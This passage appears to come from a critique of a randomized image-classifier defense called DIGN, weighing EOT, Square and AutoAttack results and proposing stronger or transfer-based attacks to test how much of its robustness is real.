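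The flat EOT curve is less convincing. Extra draws cannot correct an average gradient that the filter has made uninformative, and Ye and colleagues measured the cosines only without the filter. The Square result is ambiguous. Square left slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack's 76.11%, even though AutoAttack's scoring was stricter. AutoAttack counted an image as broken once an attack had succeeded, whereas Ye and colleagues scored Square by average accuracy over 16 fresh draws. Square is a random search, so its matching the gradient-based attacks suggests that those attacks are missing adversarial examples. Moreover, accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5 was 82.22%, almost identical to the clean 82.31%, whereas the baseline fell to 58.18%.

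The measurements show that attacks on DIGN need more computation, but not how much of the additional accuracy would survive an attacker who uses it. An attack with several hundred draws per step, restarts and several losses would help to settle the question. A test needing less computation could build adversarial images on the frozen baseline, which shares nearly all of DIGN's weights, and try them on DIGN. With pixel noise added, the baseline's gradients agree well enough for 20 draws to suffice.
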